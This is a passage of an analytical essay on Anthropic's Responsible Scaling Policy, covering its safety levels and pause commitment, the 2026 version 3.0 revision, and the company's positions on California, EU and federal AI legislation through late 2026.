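The 2023 policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program was at level 1. Claude was at level 2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was not yet more useful to an attacker than a search engine. A level-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic had only sketched level 4, where a model might become the world's main source of a serious security threat.

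Under the policy, if a model showed the dangerous capabilities of any given level, Anthropic would neither deploy it nor train a more powerful one until that level's safeguards were in place. In its answers to the British government around the time of the summit, Anthropic called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy, and stressed that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

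The rule depends on noticing the danger in time. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. At Amodei's growth rate of eightfold a year, that would take about eight months. The company also wanted a sixfold safety margin, so a test should give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model tested just below that level could grow fourfold before the next test and still have at most two thirds of the dangerous amount. The margin works only if dangerous skills grow fairly smoothly with computing power, and Amodei had just told his audience that they can appear without warning.

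### The level-3 rule for weapons

A model reached level 3 for weapons when experts judged that it would offer practical help, beyond what was already available, to someone planning mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to secure the model's weights so well that criminals and terrorists could not steal them and even a state would need significant effort to do so. It also had to ensure that the released model never produced the dangerous information, even when leading weapons experts and AI engineers worked together to extract it. Amodei thought meeting this last requirement would take research breakthroughs.

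If a test gave a warning during training and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too strict. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the company had the safeguards ready. If the model had already passed the threshold unnoticed, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its executives would consider deleting them.

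In practice, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. The company activated its level-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure they were necessary. These safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

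The rule partly worked, since it made Anthropic build protections and use them while the evidence was still uncertain. But the protections fall short of the standard Amodei described at Bletchley. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for safeguards that are hard to bypass reliably, and warns that the company cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

### Objections in 2023

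The most obvious objection was that Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it. Amodei answered that the RSP was a formal directive of the company's board, which was ultimately accountable to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. One officer was responsible for compliance, and the company planned to add a whistleblower policy. These arrangements make it harder for an executive to ignore the policy, but the board can still change it.

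Amodei said at Bletchley that Anthropic had to define level 4 rigorously by the time it reached level 3. Nine months after activating its level-3 safeguards, Anthropic still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

Other critics disliked the phrase "responsible scaling" because it implied that companies should keep building stronger models. They wanted the default to be that developers would not train a more powerful model unless they had a good reason. Some also thought the policy was really about deployment, since it was much clearer on how to release a model safely than on whether to build it at all. Anthropic could fairly reply that its commitment to pause covered training too, and that it had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also argued that the rule gave it a reason to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow it to resume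 scaling. These arguments do not answer the critics who wanted a different default.

Some also worried that legislators would see companies regulating themselves and decide that laws could wait. The post responds that the policy is not an alternative to regulation. That statement made Anthropic's intention clear, but a voluntary policy can make legislators complacent whatever its author intends. The company's behavior once legislators began writing bills is a better test than the statement.

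### California and Europe

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would require developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan. It would also bar them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. This ban would come close to making Anthropic's if-then rule law.

In a July letter, Anthropic told legislators that it did not support the bill as written. It objected to a new state agency and to broad powers to penalize companies before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew what the best safety practices were. It preferred that companies publish their own safety plans and be liable if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic requested, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he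 was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The July letter is hard to reconcile with the idea of the RSP as a prototype, because the main merit of the if-then rule is that it applies before anyone is hurt, and Anthropic was asking the state to act mostly afterwards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defended the company's caution in 2023 and 2024. He argued that the dangers were still vague then, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic concluded that companies should first have to disclose their safety procedures and test results, and that legislators could use this evidence to write stricter rules later.

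SB 53, which California passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, follows that approach. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and, in 2026, Illinois' SB 315. Anthropic says the principles behind the RSP and similar policies helped inform such laws. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, which they consider a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

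California's SB 53 did not adopt the halt condition. It lets developers decide what would make them stop, and they may change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version with their reasons. The objection that a company can change its own policy therefore also applies to the law. Anthropic keeps the framework it published to comply with SB 53 separate from the RSP, which remains voluntary.

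The EU's code of practice comes closer. Its signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. Signing is voluntary, though the AI Act behind the code is binding. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, it praised the code as an example of "flexible safety standards" that could preserve innovation.

Anthropic asked less of the federal government in 2025 than it had in June 2023, when it proposed a registry of training runs and, eventually, compulsory outside testing. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the Trump administration's plans to speed up permits for data centers and energy, and described export controls and transparency standards as the crucial next steps. Amodei also publicly opposed an attempt that year to stop states from regulating AI when there was no federal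 law to replace their rules. He later wrote that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. He may have judged Congress correctly, but it means that for a time Anthropic was not publicly pressing for the testing and auditing regimes he had described at Bletchley.

### The 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its level-3 protections, but moved stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, to its recommendations for the industry.

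Anthropic justified this mainly with a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also had practical reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, Washington had become less interested in regulation, and some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

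Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The new policy still promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy promises no delay if a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in that situation, and it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

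In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses its models and explains why it went ahead with them. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders had concluded Anthropic broke its word, and asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one Anthropic executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexibility to being bound in advance.

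The old commitment was never absolute. As Williams and Freund point out, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where a developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, many people took the pledge to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

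Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably, because they think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that the company will be assessing itself and that other developers will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, the usual solution to such problems.

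This last point seems the strongest. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it described its commitment as unilateral, so competition alone cannot explain the change. The company's view of how soon governments would act had changed. It had hoped that governments would be helping to put the hardest safeguards in place by the time they became necessary. With the revision, Anthropic in effect admitted that the RSP could not substitute for regulation in the meantime. It has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.3 by the end of May 2026.

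### The charge of regulatory capture

Safety advocates complained that Anthropic was doing too little, while the Trump administration accused it of wanting too much regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends its industry's rules to its own advantage. Sacks claimed that Anthropic was behind a rush of state laws that was hurting startups.

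Amodei replied a week later in a statement on American leadership in AI. He listed the company's work with the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, and noted that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan. He said SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption Anthropic had supported. He added that many startups were Anthropic's customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

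The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large rivals from a law that requires what it already does. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, so the advantage is probably small. Anthropic's later proposals also fit poorly with the charge that it is trying to capture its regulator. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 recommends that compliance with a federal law should not protect developers from lawsuits under state law (Anthropic, 2026), a protection that a company with that aim would be expected to want.

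### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

The June framework goes well beyond transparency, which Anthropic's *Policy* page now calls "not sufficient" for the most serious risks. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic suggested in 2023, but the financial test would exclude small companies.

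Covered developers would have to test their models for the same four kinds of risk that Amodei listed in his June call for mandatory testing. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its opinion of the developer's risk report. If the evaluator or the developer found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offered these powers as options for policymakers, along with checks on them, such as requiring the agency to go to court.

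This brings back much of the if-then rule, with someone other than Anthropic checking whether its condition has been met. It is also much closer than SB 53 to what Amodei described at Bletchley. But the proposed penalties restrict only the release and use of models, whereas the 2023 rule also applied to training.

In October Anthropic pitched Congress a draft bill that seems narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. But the word "imminent" could matter a lot, because a model that makes biological weapons easier to build may be very dangerous long before anyone is about to use one. Bot Mutiny's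 *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, adds that developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, and that the bill would override some state laws.

Anthropic's most recent position comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), which proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors and govern the pace of frontier development. These last two proposals cover the development of models as well as their release, so they partly fill the gap in the June framework. Amodei wanted the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing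 the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on that and on keeping developers liable for harm, but considered even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He wants to slow down instead, and Anthropic has started to do so on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require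 a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The six-week delay shows that Anthropic can hold back while its rivals carry on, which weakens the case it made in February against promising to do so. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose the length itself. Making every developer wait longer would require a law. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have called for AI legislation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but the White House may not be receptive.
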